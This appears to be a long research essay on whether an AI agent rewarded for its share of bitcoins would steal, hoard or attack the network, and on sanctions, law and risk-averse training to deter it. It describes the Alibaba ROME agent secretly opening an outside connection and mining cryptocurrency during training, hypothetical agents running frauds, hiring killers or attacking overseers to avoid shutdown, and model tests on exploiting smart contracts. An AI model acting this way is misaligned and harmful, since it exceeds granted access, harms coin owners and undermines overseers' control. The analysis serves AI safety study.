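One proposed defence was for trusted servers to publish a running list of accepted blocks, which mining pools would follow even if a longer branch appeared. According to the post *Monero community input needed*, the code had existed since 2014 but had never been used this way on the live network, and the defence would work only if most of the large honest pools took part. The post also acknowledged that these pools would be acting much like a majority colluding against a minority.

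In *Selfish mining mitigations (Publish or Perish)*, the pseudonymous developer tevador suggested two changes to the rules. Under the first, a block that arrives more than five seconds after a rival at the same height adds no weight to its branch, unless that branch is at least three blocks longer. This would cut the share of rewards going to a pool with 48% of the mining power from about 88% to about 64%, still well above its fair share.

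The second change would target the incentive more directly by splitting the reward for each position in the chain equally among everyone who found a valid block there. This would include miners whose blocks the network had discarded, as long as later blocks recorded them in time. Discarded blocks would also count towards the difficulty. An attacker would then have to get at least 20 blocks ahead to take away a rival's pay or make the puzzle easier by wasting the rival's work. tevador had not yet simulated the exact effect, and every user would have to adopt the new rules.

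Qubic eventually left Monero voluntarily. MetaTrader's *Qubic Launches Dogecoin Mining Phase 3* quotes the project's announcement of 23 April 2026 that it had finished moving its mining from Monero to Dogecoin.

### France and the world's gold

Qubic gained from its rivals' losses only if it destroyed enough of their blocks. A large holder can also do harm without attacking anyone, by acquiring money and keeping it. The best-known example is France, which accumulated gold before and during the Great Depression.

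In the 1920s most large economies were on the gold standard. Their central banks promised to exchange banknotes for gold at a fixed rate, so the amount of gold a bank held limited the notes it could safely issue. Mining added to the world's gold only slowly, so a country that wanted a much larger share had to get most of it from other countries.

France's share of the world's gold reserves rose from 7% in 1927 to 27% in 1932, according to economist Douglas Irwin's *The French Gold Sink and the Great Deflation of 1929–32* (2012). The government had stabilised the franc at about a fifth of its pre-war value, which made French exports cheap and encouraged people who had moved their savings abroad to bring them home. Foreigners settled the resulting net payments to France partly in gold, so France increased its share without theft or sabotage.

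Normally, when gold flows into a country, its central bank can issue more money. Prices there rise, its exports become less attractive, and some of the gold flows out again. The Bank of France interrupted this process by letting its gold grow much faster than its notes and deposits. Gold covered about 40% of those notes and deposits in 1928 and nearly 80% by the end of 1932, although the law required only 35%.

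Suppose the world has 100 tonnes of gold and every central bank issues notes worth 2.5 times its gold, so gold covers 40% of the notes' value.

| | French gold | French notes | Other countries' gold | Other countries' notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 7 | 17.5 | 93 | 232.5 |
| France takes 20 tonnes and keeps 40% cover | 27 | 67.5 | 73 | 182.5 |
| France takes 20 tonnes and raises its cover to 80% | 27 | 33.75 | 73 | 182.5 |

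In the second row, the world still has notes worth 250 and only their location has changed. In the third, it has 216.25, or 13.5% less. If people spend money as quickly as before and produce as many goods, prices must fall by 13.5% too. But in the 1930s, wages and debts didn't fall as fast as prices, so employers cut jobs and borrowers went bankrupt.

Irwin estimated how world prices would have moved if their earlier relationship with the world's gold reserves had continued. In his simulation, prices rise slightly between 1929 and 1933 instead of collapsing. He blames France somewhat more than the United States, which also held far more gold than it needed, and concludes that central banks could have avoided the deflation by keeping their 1928 cover ratios.

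The size of the French contribution is disputed. In their history of American money, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz mostly blamed the Federal Reserve, which raised interest rates in 1928 and later let thousands of banks fail, though Friedman later came to think that France had played a larger part. Irwin's simulation also assumes that the old link between gold and prices would have held through a banking crisis. Some of the hoarding was a response to the crisis, as frightened central banks exchanged their foreign currencies for gold, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

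The Bank of France was trying to keep the franc safe, not simply to maximise its share, and most of the harm was a side effect of that policy. Memories of inflation made the bank cautious, and, as the economist Barry Eichengreen stressed in 1986, the law restricted its ability to put more money into circulation by buying government bonds.

The company's agent has a stronger motive to hoard, but its hoarding would do far less damage today. Few people earn wages or owe debts in bitcoins, and no large economy ties its money supply to its central bank's bitcoin holdings. If the agent bought a quarter of all bitcoins and never sold them, the price of a bitcoin would rise, and the people who sold to it would have dollars to spend. The French result would be relevant if a capped currency were an economy's main money. A single hoarder with a quarter of the supply could then push down prices for millions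 of people without breaking any rule.

### Agents with wallets

AI systems can now hold and spend cryptocurrency themselves. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent much like the company's, with a wallet and an instruction to increase its holdings. In this scenario, the agent launches a pyramid scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money.

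The scheme runs as a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds coins and pays them out by fixed rules. Usually nobody can alter the program once it is running, not even its author, so it could keep collecting money from new victims after the company had switched the agent off. Bitcoin supports only very simple contracts, so the company's agent would need to work on another network, such as Ethereum, and exchange its profits for bitcoins.

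Smart contracts could also help an agent hire accomplices. A criminal normally has to worry that an anonymous client won't pay, but a contract can hold the money and release it automatically when the work is done. In Marino and Juels' most extreme example, the agent bets on the deaths of political figures and then offers a reward for killing them. The agent would then profit from the murders even without the victims' keys. The scheme requires somebody willing to take the bet and a reliable way to report the deaths to the contract.

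These arguments concern what could happen, and the paper also describes obstacles. Agents eventually need to exchange their coins for ordinary money, goods or computer time, and many exchanges check their customers' identities. The issuers of some dollar-backed coins can also freeze them. Marino and Juels think a capable agent could get around these controls by choosing lax exchanges or using services that mix different people's coins to hide their origin.

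In a well-known case from 2024, an AI agent named Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing $GOAT, a joke currency associated with it. After learning about the coin, the agent began promoting it online, and its holding rose in value to more than $1 million. The gain came from a higher price while the agent's share of the coins stayed the same, so an objective of maximising that share would not have rewarded the promotion. If the agent had wanted to buy more $GOAT, it would have had a reason to talk the price down first.

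### Finding contracts to rob

Flaws in smart contracts give an agent a more direct way to take coins. In December 2025, Anthropic published tests of ten models on 405 contracts that people had robbed between 2020 and 2025. The tests ran on simulated copies of the blockchains. Together, the models broke 207 of the contracts and took about $550 million in simulated money.

The models' training data might have included accounts of the older robberies, but Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also found ways to take a combined $4.6 million from contracts robbed after that data ended. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 searched 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws and found two new flaws that would have let a thief take $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so a thief who used it would have made little profit.

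Those models are now a year old, and a more capable or cheaper one would make the search more profitable. The results are evidence about whether an agent can find a way to steal, but not about whether it would choose to, because the researchers told the models to look for flaws. People committed the original thefts. If an operator deliberately uses a model to exploit somebody else's contract, the operator is the thief, whereas the thought experiment concerns an agent that decides to steal when its operator has asked only for more coins.

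Outsiders may find it hard to tell these cases apart. A blockchain records the address that received the money but, as Marino and Juels point out, not whether a person or an AI agent controls that address. If an agent robbed a contract by itself, the victims would probably report an unknown hacker.

### An agent that mined during training

The closest real incident so far happened at the Chinese company Alibaba, where a team used reinforcement learning to train a language-model agent named ROME to carry out long programming tasks. *Let It Flow*, the team's technical report from the end of 2025, describes how the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's servers during training. The team first assumed that it had misconfigured something or that an outsider had broken in. But the alerts kept returning, and the researchers found that they coincided with periods in the training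 records when the agent was running its own commands.

The agent had opened a hidden connection to a computer outside the company. It had also used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its assigned tasks, and the team described the behaviour as a side effect of letting the agent use tools freely while reinforcement learning optimised its performance.

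The AI system in this case, ROME, acted by itself. The apple games couldn't test whether a system would discover a harmful strategy, because they had a weapon built in. ROME passed that test, since it had to produce a working series of commands, though its general training had presumably included plenty of text about mining.

The incident is much weaker evidence about incentives. ROME was rewarded for completing programming tasks, not for owning coins, so mining would have raised its score only if the money or the outside connection helped with a task. The report gives no evidence that either did, and no figure for how much the agent mined. The agent may have been acquiring resources for later use, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, or imitating intruders who break into servers to mine currency. The main victim was Alibaba, which paid for the electricity and lost computing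 time. Other owners of the currency lost almost nothing, since one more small miner hardly changes anybody else's share.

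## When trade pays better than taking: sanctions, rivals and law

Alibaba's firewall detected ROME's mining, and volunteers published some of the blocks that Qubic was hiding. An agent that tries to take other people's coins is likely to meet similar resistance. Economists have long studied when resistance, or the victims' ability to leave, gives a strong party a reason to trade with weaker ones instead of robbing them.

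### A superintelligence that needs zinc

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this work to an AI system that is far more capable than any person and gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc, and humans own the zinc. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, the humans can do nothing, or they can pay to recover the zinc and punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity. Thompson uses letters for the payoffs. These numbers satisfy his conditions:

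| What happens | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI buys the zinc | 4 | 4 |
| The AI steals it and the humans do nothing | 10 | −10 |
| The AI steals it and the humans punish the theft | −5 | −3 |

After a theft, the humans prefer losing 3 to losing 10, so they punish the AI. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc. But if the humans would lose 12 by punishing, they would put up with the theft, and the AI would steal. So punishment deters theft only if it hurts the AI enough and the humans lose less by punishing than by putting up with the theft. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive. An agent that took a thousandth of a coin from each of a million wallets would gain 1,000 coins, and few of its victims would find it worthwhile to sue.

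The model assumes that humans notice every theft and know who did it. If they catch only a fraction q of thefts, stealing is worth 10 − 15q on average, so with these numbers they have to catch at least 40% for trade to pay as well as stealing.

It also assumes that they get the zinc back. A court can't reverse a bitcoin payment, or seize coins without the key. If the authorities switched the agent off but its coins stayed in the wallet, and the company's program still counted them, the theft would have permanently raised the agent's score. To deter this agent, a sanction has to take its coins or prevent it from gaining more.

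### When nobody can punish the AI

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and that people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The AI can now steal everything, or it can skim, taking little enough that people stay. Suppose stealing everything brings in 100 units in the first year and 10 a year after people have left, while skimming brings in 40 every year. If the AI values next year's zinc at a fraction δ of this year's, skimming is better when

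δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40

or when δ is at least two thirds. By skimming, the AI gives up 60 units in the first year. In return it gets 40 units instead of 10 in every later year, which is worth the wait if it is patient enough.

Fleeing helps people only if the rival takes less, which Thompson assumes. If there is no rival, or the rivals collude, people can't escape, but being robbed still gives them less reason to produce. The same formula then determines whether the AI gains more by taxing people or robbing them. Thompson expects the AI to be patient, because a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan.

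In the bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough zinc for themselves, so there is hardly anything to steal. The AI then does better by paying them in advance to make more, as long as it's willing to wait for delivery. The idea comes from a study of how people traded with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

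### Why a settled bandit takes less

The tax version of this argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A passing bandit takes everything, so people stop producing. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more in the long run by taking only part of what people earn. Olson's example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but also suppressed bandits. Most people in his territory seem to have preferred him to the bandits, although he robbed them continuously and the bandits soon moved on.

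Olson shows when such a ruler stops raising taxes. Suppose he takes a third of all income, and raising one more dollar in tax would discourage enough work to reduce national income by three dollars. He would gain a dollar and lose a dollar of his existing revenue, so he has no reason to raise taxes further. A ruler who depends more on the whole economy has more reason for restraint. A ruling majority that also earned a third of the country's income through its own work would lose two dollars for the one it gained, so it would choose a lower tax.

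This restraint disappears when the ruler expects to lose power soon. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by printing money, refusing to pay debts and seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. A capped currency prevents the printing but not the defaults or seizures.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) gives a reason to doubt that settled bandits are so much better than roving ones. Olson treats them much like profit-maximisers, which Stalin and Mao were not. The coin agent is closer to Olson's ruler in that it maximises one quantity, but that quantity is its share of the money supply, not the income of the people it might rob.

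### Zinc grows back and coins don't

Thompson's AI spares people because they will make more zinc next year, but the only new bitcoins will be the few that miners have yet to issue. Suppose other people own 90 coins and the agent can take them without any risk of punishment. It can take all 90 at once, or a tenth of what they have left each year.

| Total after ten years | Rob everyone at once | Take part each year |
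| --- | --- | --- |
| Zinc, with the numbers used above | 190 units | 400 units |
| Coins | 90 | 58.6 |

The agent can never get more than 90 coins, however long it waits, and a daily reward gives it a reason to get them early. Patience therefore doesn't protect coin owners as it does Thompson's zinc producers. If only spendable coins count, a larger share also gives the agent more reason to destroy other people's coins, whereas in Olson's argument a larger stake makes a ruler gentler.

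Other people's production still matters to an agent that has to earn its coins, because customers need a reason to buy translations and the means to pay for them. But the agent values their prosperity only as far as it brings in coins. If a recession forced people to sell their saved coins, the agent could buy them with its dollars.

Another difference is that people who leave a currency sell their coins to somebody else, whereas zinc producers who leave take their future output with them. If many people sell, the price falls and the agent can buy more coins with the same dollars. Owners can protect themselves better by moving their coins out of reach than by selling them, for instance by keeping the key on a device that never connects to the internet.

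The threat to produce nothing fails for a similar reason, since nearly all the coins already exist. An owner can refuse to hand over a key, but that protects the coins only if the agent can't get the key another way. The result about sanctions therefore applies to the coin agent, while the arguments from patience and future output largely fail. The ability to leave helps mainly when it stops the agent from getting coins.

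### Leaving the currency or changing its rules

A bitcoin has value only because other people will accept it. Because the price of bitcoin doesn't affect the agent's score, the agent would have reason to avoid frightening people away from the currency only if it needed to buy computing power with coins, or if it expected the company to switch it off once its coins could no longer pay the rent.

Users can also change the rules. In 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought a company that owned a large block of Steem, the currency of a social network. Opponents copied the ledger to start a new currency, Hive, which preserved most people's balances but left out the company's coins. Bitcoin users could in principle exclude a thief's coins in the same way.

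Whether this would deter the agent depends on which ledger the company's program reads. If the program kept reading the old ledger, the agent would lose nothing and could buy abandoned coins very cheaply. If it read the new one, the agent's score would fall to zero, as strong a sanction as any court could impose. The company could promise in advance to count whichever ledger most other users adopt, which would give its agent a reason not to provoke them.

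It's hard to get millions of people to make such a change. Olson argues that large groups rarely organise themselves voluntarily because someone who works to protect a million people bears the whole burden and gets about a millionth of the benefit. Even small changes are difficult. Many recipients of bitcoins wait for six blocks before treating a payment as final, and *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (2025) reports that much of the software people use has this number built in. Monero's users had advance notice of an attack but still had to rely largely on a few volunteers.

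### What it costs to attack the network

*Options and Futures Imperil Bitcoin's Security*, a 2024 paper by Soroush Farokhnia and Amir Goharshady, describes how somebody could profit from damaging Bitcoin. The attacker bets that the price will fall, secretly mines a branch long enough to replace six blocks, and publishes it. The attacker makes money from the crash, which defeats the usual argument that miners wouldn't do this because they earn bitcoins and don't want the price to fall.

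*Sabotaging Bitcoin* argues that the plan would fail in practice. It considers an attacker with 30% of all mining power. Someone starting from nothing would have to add 43% to existing mining power to hold 30% of the new total. That would take about two years of the leading manufacturer's spare output and around 9.5 gigawatts of electricity, nearly twice what Meta plans for its data centre in Louisiana. Buying, financing and running the machines would cost about $7.7 billion, and the buildings another $27 billion.

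The bet is just as hard to arrange. The post's budget for the attack is $7.5 billion, excluding buildings. To make twice that from a 20% fall in price, the attacker would need a position of about $83 billion, one and a half times the peak total of outstanding bitcoin options in the previous year, and would have to put down about $8.3 billion. If the price rose too far before the attack succeeded, the exchange would close the position and the attacker would lose that money. In nine of the twelve months of 2025, a similar bet placed at the start of the month would have been closed this way before the month ended. Even if the bet won, an exchange that couldn't collect from the losers might cancel part of the profit.

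A pool that already had 30% of the mining power would avoid most of these expenses. It would probably give up no more than 4,590 coins while mining in secret. But its blocks would be missing for about 17 days on average, so other miners would have time to notice and work out who was responsible.

The coin agent has less to lose than a human miner. If the attack cut the price from $100,000 to $80,000 for a year, a miner with 30% of the mining power would lose almost $1 billion in income on the coins it earns that year, about 49,000. (*Sabotaging Bitcoin* gives a higher figure, apparently because it counts blocks as coins.) The agent's goal doesn't depend on the coins' dollar value, and after the crash it could replace the 4,590 coins it gave up for $367 million instead of $459 million.

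| Obstacle | Would it deter an agent that ignores the price? |
| --- | --- |
| The stolen coins become worthless | Only if it needs to spend them, or fears shutdown |
| Other owners sell and leave | No, because it can buy their coins cheaply |
| Users move to a ledger without its coins | Only if its score follows them |
| The attack uses up coins, or dollars that could buy coins | Yes |
| Others discover the attack and take its coins | Yes |

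Price therefore no longer deters the agent, but cost and the risk of detection still do. The high cost protects the network far better than it protects individual owners, because an agent can steal a key without buying any mining machines.

### What the law forbids

Most of the harmful strategies available to the agent are illegal. Taking coins with a stolen key is theft, and breaking into the computer that holds the key is usually a separate crime. Lying to people to get their coins is fraud. In the United States, the Commodity Exchange Act forbids spoofing, manipulating the price of a commodity and cornering its supply. American courts have treated bitcoin as a commodity. The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation also bans market manipulation.

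Competition law prohibits price-fixing and bars dominant companies from using unfair methods to shut out competitors, but it doesn't punish a company merely for being large. An agent that earned half of all bitcoins and kept them would probably break no law. If it then used its position to dictate the price, prosecutors might call that cornering the market.

The law can't punish the agent itself. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that AI systems currently have no legal rights or duties and are their owners' property. Responsibility therefore has to fall on people and companies. Theft and fraud normally require intent, so a company that had asked only for more coins might avoid conviction. This defence would be much weaker if the company learned of the thefts and left the agent running.

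Victims can also sue for compensation, usually by showing that the company didn't take reasonable care. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misled about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously.

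Compensation works only if the company can pay. If its main asset is the agent's wallet and only the agent has the key, the victims could win their case and get nothing. Fines don't affect the agent directly unless the company pays them out of the agent's coins. They mainly give the company a reason to supervise the agent or choose a different objective.

A recent American case shows how hard it can be to apply these laws to software that releases money automatically. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself on Mango Markets, an exchange run by smart contracts, and drove up the price of its coin, MNGO. He used his paper profits as security to borrow about $110 million of other customers' cryptocurrency, and later returned about $67 million. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation in April 2024.

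In May 2025, the judge threw out all three of Eisenberg's convictions. He overturned two because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong place, and acquitted Eisenberg of the third, wire fraud, because they hadn't proved that he made a false statement. The software he borrowed the coins from hadn't required him to promise anything. An agent that found a similar flaw could also take the coins without lying to anyone, and prosecutors would then also have to show what its owner intended.

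### If the agent is much more capable than people

Nate Soares, who expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that trade and deterrence both fail against a sufficiently capable AI. He says an AI that is indifferent to people and can use almost any energy or matter wouldn't have to choose between the sun and life on Earth. It would trade with people only until it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. It would also have a reason to eliminate them early, because people who had built one superintelligence could build a competitor.

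Thompson would reply with *comparative advantage*: even if the AI is better than people at everything, it can still profit from their work because its own time is more valuable elsewhere. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* objects that this assumes the workers continue to exist. An AI that can seize their land and sunlight will compare what people produce with those resources to what it could produce with them itself. Car owners made the same comparison about horses, which could still pull carts but weren't always worth the cost of feeding them.

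The AI in Thompson's model can steal zinc but can't remove the people and run the mines itself. The model therefore applies only to an AI that still needs people or finds it expensive to replace them.

In a reply to Soares, the researcher Paul Christiano accepts that an AI takeover could kill billions but doubts that an AI would kill them for resources. He guesses that killing everyone would increase its resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, so even a slight preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain. He worries more about several AIs at war with one another, because a few days' advantage could win one of them a much larger share of all resources, even if acting sooner added almost nothing to the total.

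This estimate is little reassurance about the coin agent. People own a minute fraction of the matter in the universe, but in the company's case they own 99.9% of the bitcoins, which is nearly everything the agent is trying to get. But the agent needs their keys rather than their atoms, and killing an owner may put a key permanently out of reach. A highly capable agent would therefore be more likely to rob people than kill them, unless it expected them to fight back or change the ledger.

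### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. They argue that current law encourages conflict. Owners want to shut down an AI whose goals differ from theirs, so the AI has a reason to attack first, and threats of punishment do little to deter it when it already expects to be switched off. In their example, humans and the AI get 1,000 each if both attack and 3,000 each if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

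Enforceable contracts would let the two sides repeatedly make small trades worth 3 to each. After 1,667 trades, each would have earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack. The contracts would make peace a stable outcome, but mutual attack would also remain stable if each side expected the other to attack.

The authors don't account for later gains counting for less, and say that doing so would generally just mean more trades are needed. More trades can make up for a small reduction, but if each trade counts for less than 99.94% as much as the one before, no number of trades adds up to 5,000. With one trade a day, a party that values next year's gains at less than about 80% of this year's would therefore rather attack.

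This argument has a more basic problem when applied to the coin agent. Trade can make people richer without limit, but it can't increase the number of bitcoins. If the agent has 10 of 100 coins, it can gain at most 90 more, however many trades it makes. Salib and Goldstein recognise a similar difficulty, that trade in existing resources alone would keep the peace only until those resources had changed hands. They rely on human work remaining valuable after that, but an agent that owned all the coins would have no use for the work.

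Legal rights could still deter the agent in another way, because an agent that legally owned its coins, and could lose them to a fine, would have a reason to obey the law. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as disclosing information to regulators and not improving its own abilities without human oversight. They wouldn't give AI systems a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves. The deterrent works only while a court can take the coins, and Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity at almost no risk.

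Another argument for AI property rights doesn't depend on human work staying valuable. In AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast interview, Guive Assadi says AI systems should have the right to earn wages and own any kind of property that a person can. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that even if people did no useful work and lived off their investments, AIs that took their property would weaken the system that protects the AIs' own.

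*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, replies that AIs could respect one another's property rights while excluding humans, as people excluded dodos and, until fairly recently, people from other cultures. Assadi's argument would apply best to a coin agent with many AI rivals, each trying to avoid becoming the next victim. It would stop applying once the agent had taken every coin, because the agent could then keep the ledger on its own computers and would have no property left to gain.

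## Changing the objective or the training to weaken the incentive

Courts, competitors and other coin owners can make theft less profitable, and the company can also change what it rewards before the agent gets a wallet. Such a change can act on any of the three tests by reducing what the agent gains from harm (incentive), putting harmful actions out of reach (discovery) or stopping training from strengthening them (training). Some changes only move an incentive elsewhere instead of removing it.

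### Scoring something other than the share

The simplest change is for the company to measure the share against all the coins ever issued, or against the full 21 million. The agent would then no longer gain directly from destroying other people's coins, but it would gain just as much as before from stealing them.

The company could instead score the agent on what its coins can buy. A theft that ruined the currency would then ruin the score too. But this measure can bring back the incentive to destroy coins. Suppose 100 coins are worth $1,000 in total and the agent holds 10 of them, worth $100. If it destroys 30 coins held by others and demand for the currency stays the same, the remaining 70 are still worth $1,000, so the agent's 10 are worth $143. The agent would also have a new reason to talk up the price, as Terminal of Truths did with $GOAT.

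Scoring customers' benefit (what a translation is worth to them minus what they pay) comes closer to what the company wants, because stealing coins doesn't by itself benefit customers. However, the agent could raise its score by stealing coins to fund discounts. To prevent this, the company would have to subtract the victims' losses, which it can do only for thefts it knows about. It would also have to ask customers how much they valued the work, so the agent could gain by inventing satisfied customers.

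A fourth option is to reward coins only up to a cap, say 100. Below the cap, the agent has the same reason to steal as before. At the cap, more coins earn no extra reward, but the agent may still benefit from a reserve. If its wallet has a 1% chance of failing, a second wallet with another 100 coins cuts the chance of a shortfall to 0.01%, provided the two fail independently. The agent would steal the second 100 if the theft carried less than about a 1% risk of losing everything. Even with a modest target, the agent can also have a reason to act against overseers who might confiscate its coins.

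These conclusions rest on arithmetic. None of the experiments in earlier sections compared such measures in agents that were able to steal.

### Making each extra coin worth less

A cap makes extra coins worthless all at once, but their value can also fall gradually. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, recommend training AI systems so that each extra unit of money or computing power matters less to them than the last. Such a system would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Their preferred formula is

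utility = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Utility rises steeply at first and never exceeds 1, however large the prize.

Suppose an agent with 10% of all coins can bet them on an even chance of getting every coin or none. Its utility depends on its share, s.

| Utility | Keeping 10% | Gambling | Choice | Smallest share it would refuse to gamble |
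| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | 0.10 | 0.50 | Gambles | 50% |
| √s | 0.32 | 0.50 | Gambles | 25% |
| 1 − e^(−20s) | 0.86 | 0.50 | Keeps its coins | 3.5% |

The agent with square-root utility is risk-averse, but too mildly to refuse a bet whose prize is ten times what it already has. Even the third formula wouldn't stop the company's own agent from taking the bet, because that agent holds only 0.1% of all bitcoins and so has little to lose. It would refuse only if the company raised the 20 in the formula to about 700, or gave the agent about 35 times as many coins.

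Risk aversion also changes an agent's choice between working a week for 4 coins and trying to steal 30 at the risk of losing its own 10. With linear utility, the theft is worth trying if its chance of success is above 35%. The threshold rises to 59% with square-root utility and 94% with the third formula.

Risk aversion doesn't prevent a theft that is certain to succeed, because the theft involves no gamble and every extra coin still raises the agent's utility a little. Too much risk aversion can even encourage petty theft. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, an AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With risk aversion (α) at 0.01 per dollar, the AI cooperates, but a much more risk-averse AI would try to steal the $10.

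They mainly hope that people could afford to pay a risk-averse AI not to rebel. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping their promise to pay. A risk-neutral AI would want most of the universe in return for not rebelling, whereas one with α at 0.01 would settle for about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would want $3.94 million, which might still be a reasonable price for its work. The same preferences would lead it to refuse a bribe of any size from a stranger whose offer was less credible.

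The deal fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of getting paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and aim the proposal at systems that are not yet that powerful. They also discuss whether an AI might save its wages to gain power or disobey any instruction that even slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

A commenter also objected to the suggestion of paying AIs to reveal bad goals, arguing that employers don't pay workers for confessing to disloyalty because some would become disloyal to collect the money. The reply was that developers would pay the AI first, let it choose how to spend the money, and learn its goals from what it bought. An agent that secretly wanted coins would presumably keep them, which would also be informative.

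### Can training produce this caution?

Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic that training can make an AI risk-averse about resources, partly because developers can easily check the answers. They can use arithmetic to check whether an AI has chosen the right gamble, while judging whether it has followed an instruction well can be hard. Under Thornley and MacAskill's formula, the right choice doesn't depend on how much wealth the AI already has. Many degrees of risk aversion would also be good enough, and an AI with strange goals could still be safe if it were cautious about resources.

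But developers can train an AI only on small gambles, where it's hard to distinguish caution from indifference to risk. For an agent with 0.1% of all coins (s = 0.001), the cautious objective, 1 − e^(−20s), gives 0.0198, and the risk-neutral one, 20s, gives 0.02. Training at this scale would reward both kinds of agent almost equally, although they would make opposite choices about a gamble for the whole supply.

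In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested how far caution learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on prizes of up to $100, then offered it hypothetical prizes far larger than the world economy. Before training, it chose the safe option about 2% of the time. Training on worked answers raised this to around 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran raised it to 39%. The improvement is large, but a model with an independent 70% chance of refusing each gamble would refuse ten in a row less than 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues don't consider the method a reliable safeguard yet.

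Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing the desired character instead. They wrote first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four models to behave as if these statements were always in their instructions. The training material contained no menus of gambles with numerical odds. On altered forms of the usual test, the best-trained versions of two Qwen models chose the desired option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on such menus. On two Gemma models, the methods that trained directly on menus did at least as well as character training.

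As a side effect, the training made all four models express a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which could make a quick theft more attractive to the coin agent than a slow investment. The written character was also cautious only with the AI's own resources, and otherwise followed the user's attitude to risk. An agent trained this way might treat the wallet as the company's money and gamble with it, especially if the company had asked for as many coins as possible.

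Developers can't rely on models being cautious by default. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, found across 50 models that training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty increased risk aversion. But Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, report that newer models tend to be closer to risk-neutral. They had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a guaranteed number of tokens, which they varied. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, close to the gamble's average payoff of 10.

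Both findings could be true if ethical training makes a model more cautious while newer models do the arithmetic more consistently. The trend has exceptions. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than other recent models, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

### Giving the agent what it wants

If an agent wants something that takes few resources to provide, its developers can provide it. A March 2026 proposal called satiation applies this to agents that mostly want a high score. Developers would test how much guaranteed reward an agent needs before it prefers that to a risky attempt at more. They would then give it that much after every task, unless they caught it undermining their control. They would also add a small bonus for good work.

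Satiation could nearly remove the incentive to use harmful strategies for a reward-seeker that trusted the company. It would not work on a coin-seeker, which would be satisfied only by having all the coins. If an agent had both motives, satisfying its desire for reward could leave its desire for coins to determine its behaviour. The agent might also make less effort once most of its reward was certain.

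The idea is almost untested. Its author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly denied having preferences of its own. Developers would struggle to satisfy preferences that a model doesn't have or won't report.

### Fewer actions and shorter horizons

A chess program that can only submit legal moves will never hack its opponent's computer, however strongly its training rewards winning. The company could similarly restrict its agent to sending translations and receiving payments. This restriction affects the discovery test but leaves the incentive unchanged.

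Permitted actions can also do unexpected harm. The tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents made only legal moves, and a spoofer needs only the ability to place and cancel orders. A designer therefore has to consider what permitted actions can do in sequence as well as individually.

Shortening the period over which an agent collects reward weakens its incentive to pursue slow schemes. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes an agent that is sealed in a room with a human operator and tries to maximise only the reward it receives before the door opens. Power over the outside world can't help it, because it can affect that world only after the door opens. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the agent eventually stops having a reason to seek such power. Before then, an agent that still misunderstood its situation might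 seek it anyway.

The room would be awkward for an online translation business. The operator could rate translations inside it and deliver them later. But basing the reward on a live wallet balance would defeat the room's purpose, because the agent could raise that balance by affecting people outside.

Short episodes offer less protection without a room. If the company rewards the agent only for today's gain, the agent has no incentive to run a year-long fraud, but it can still gain from a theft that pays within the hour.

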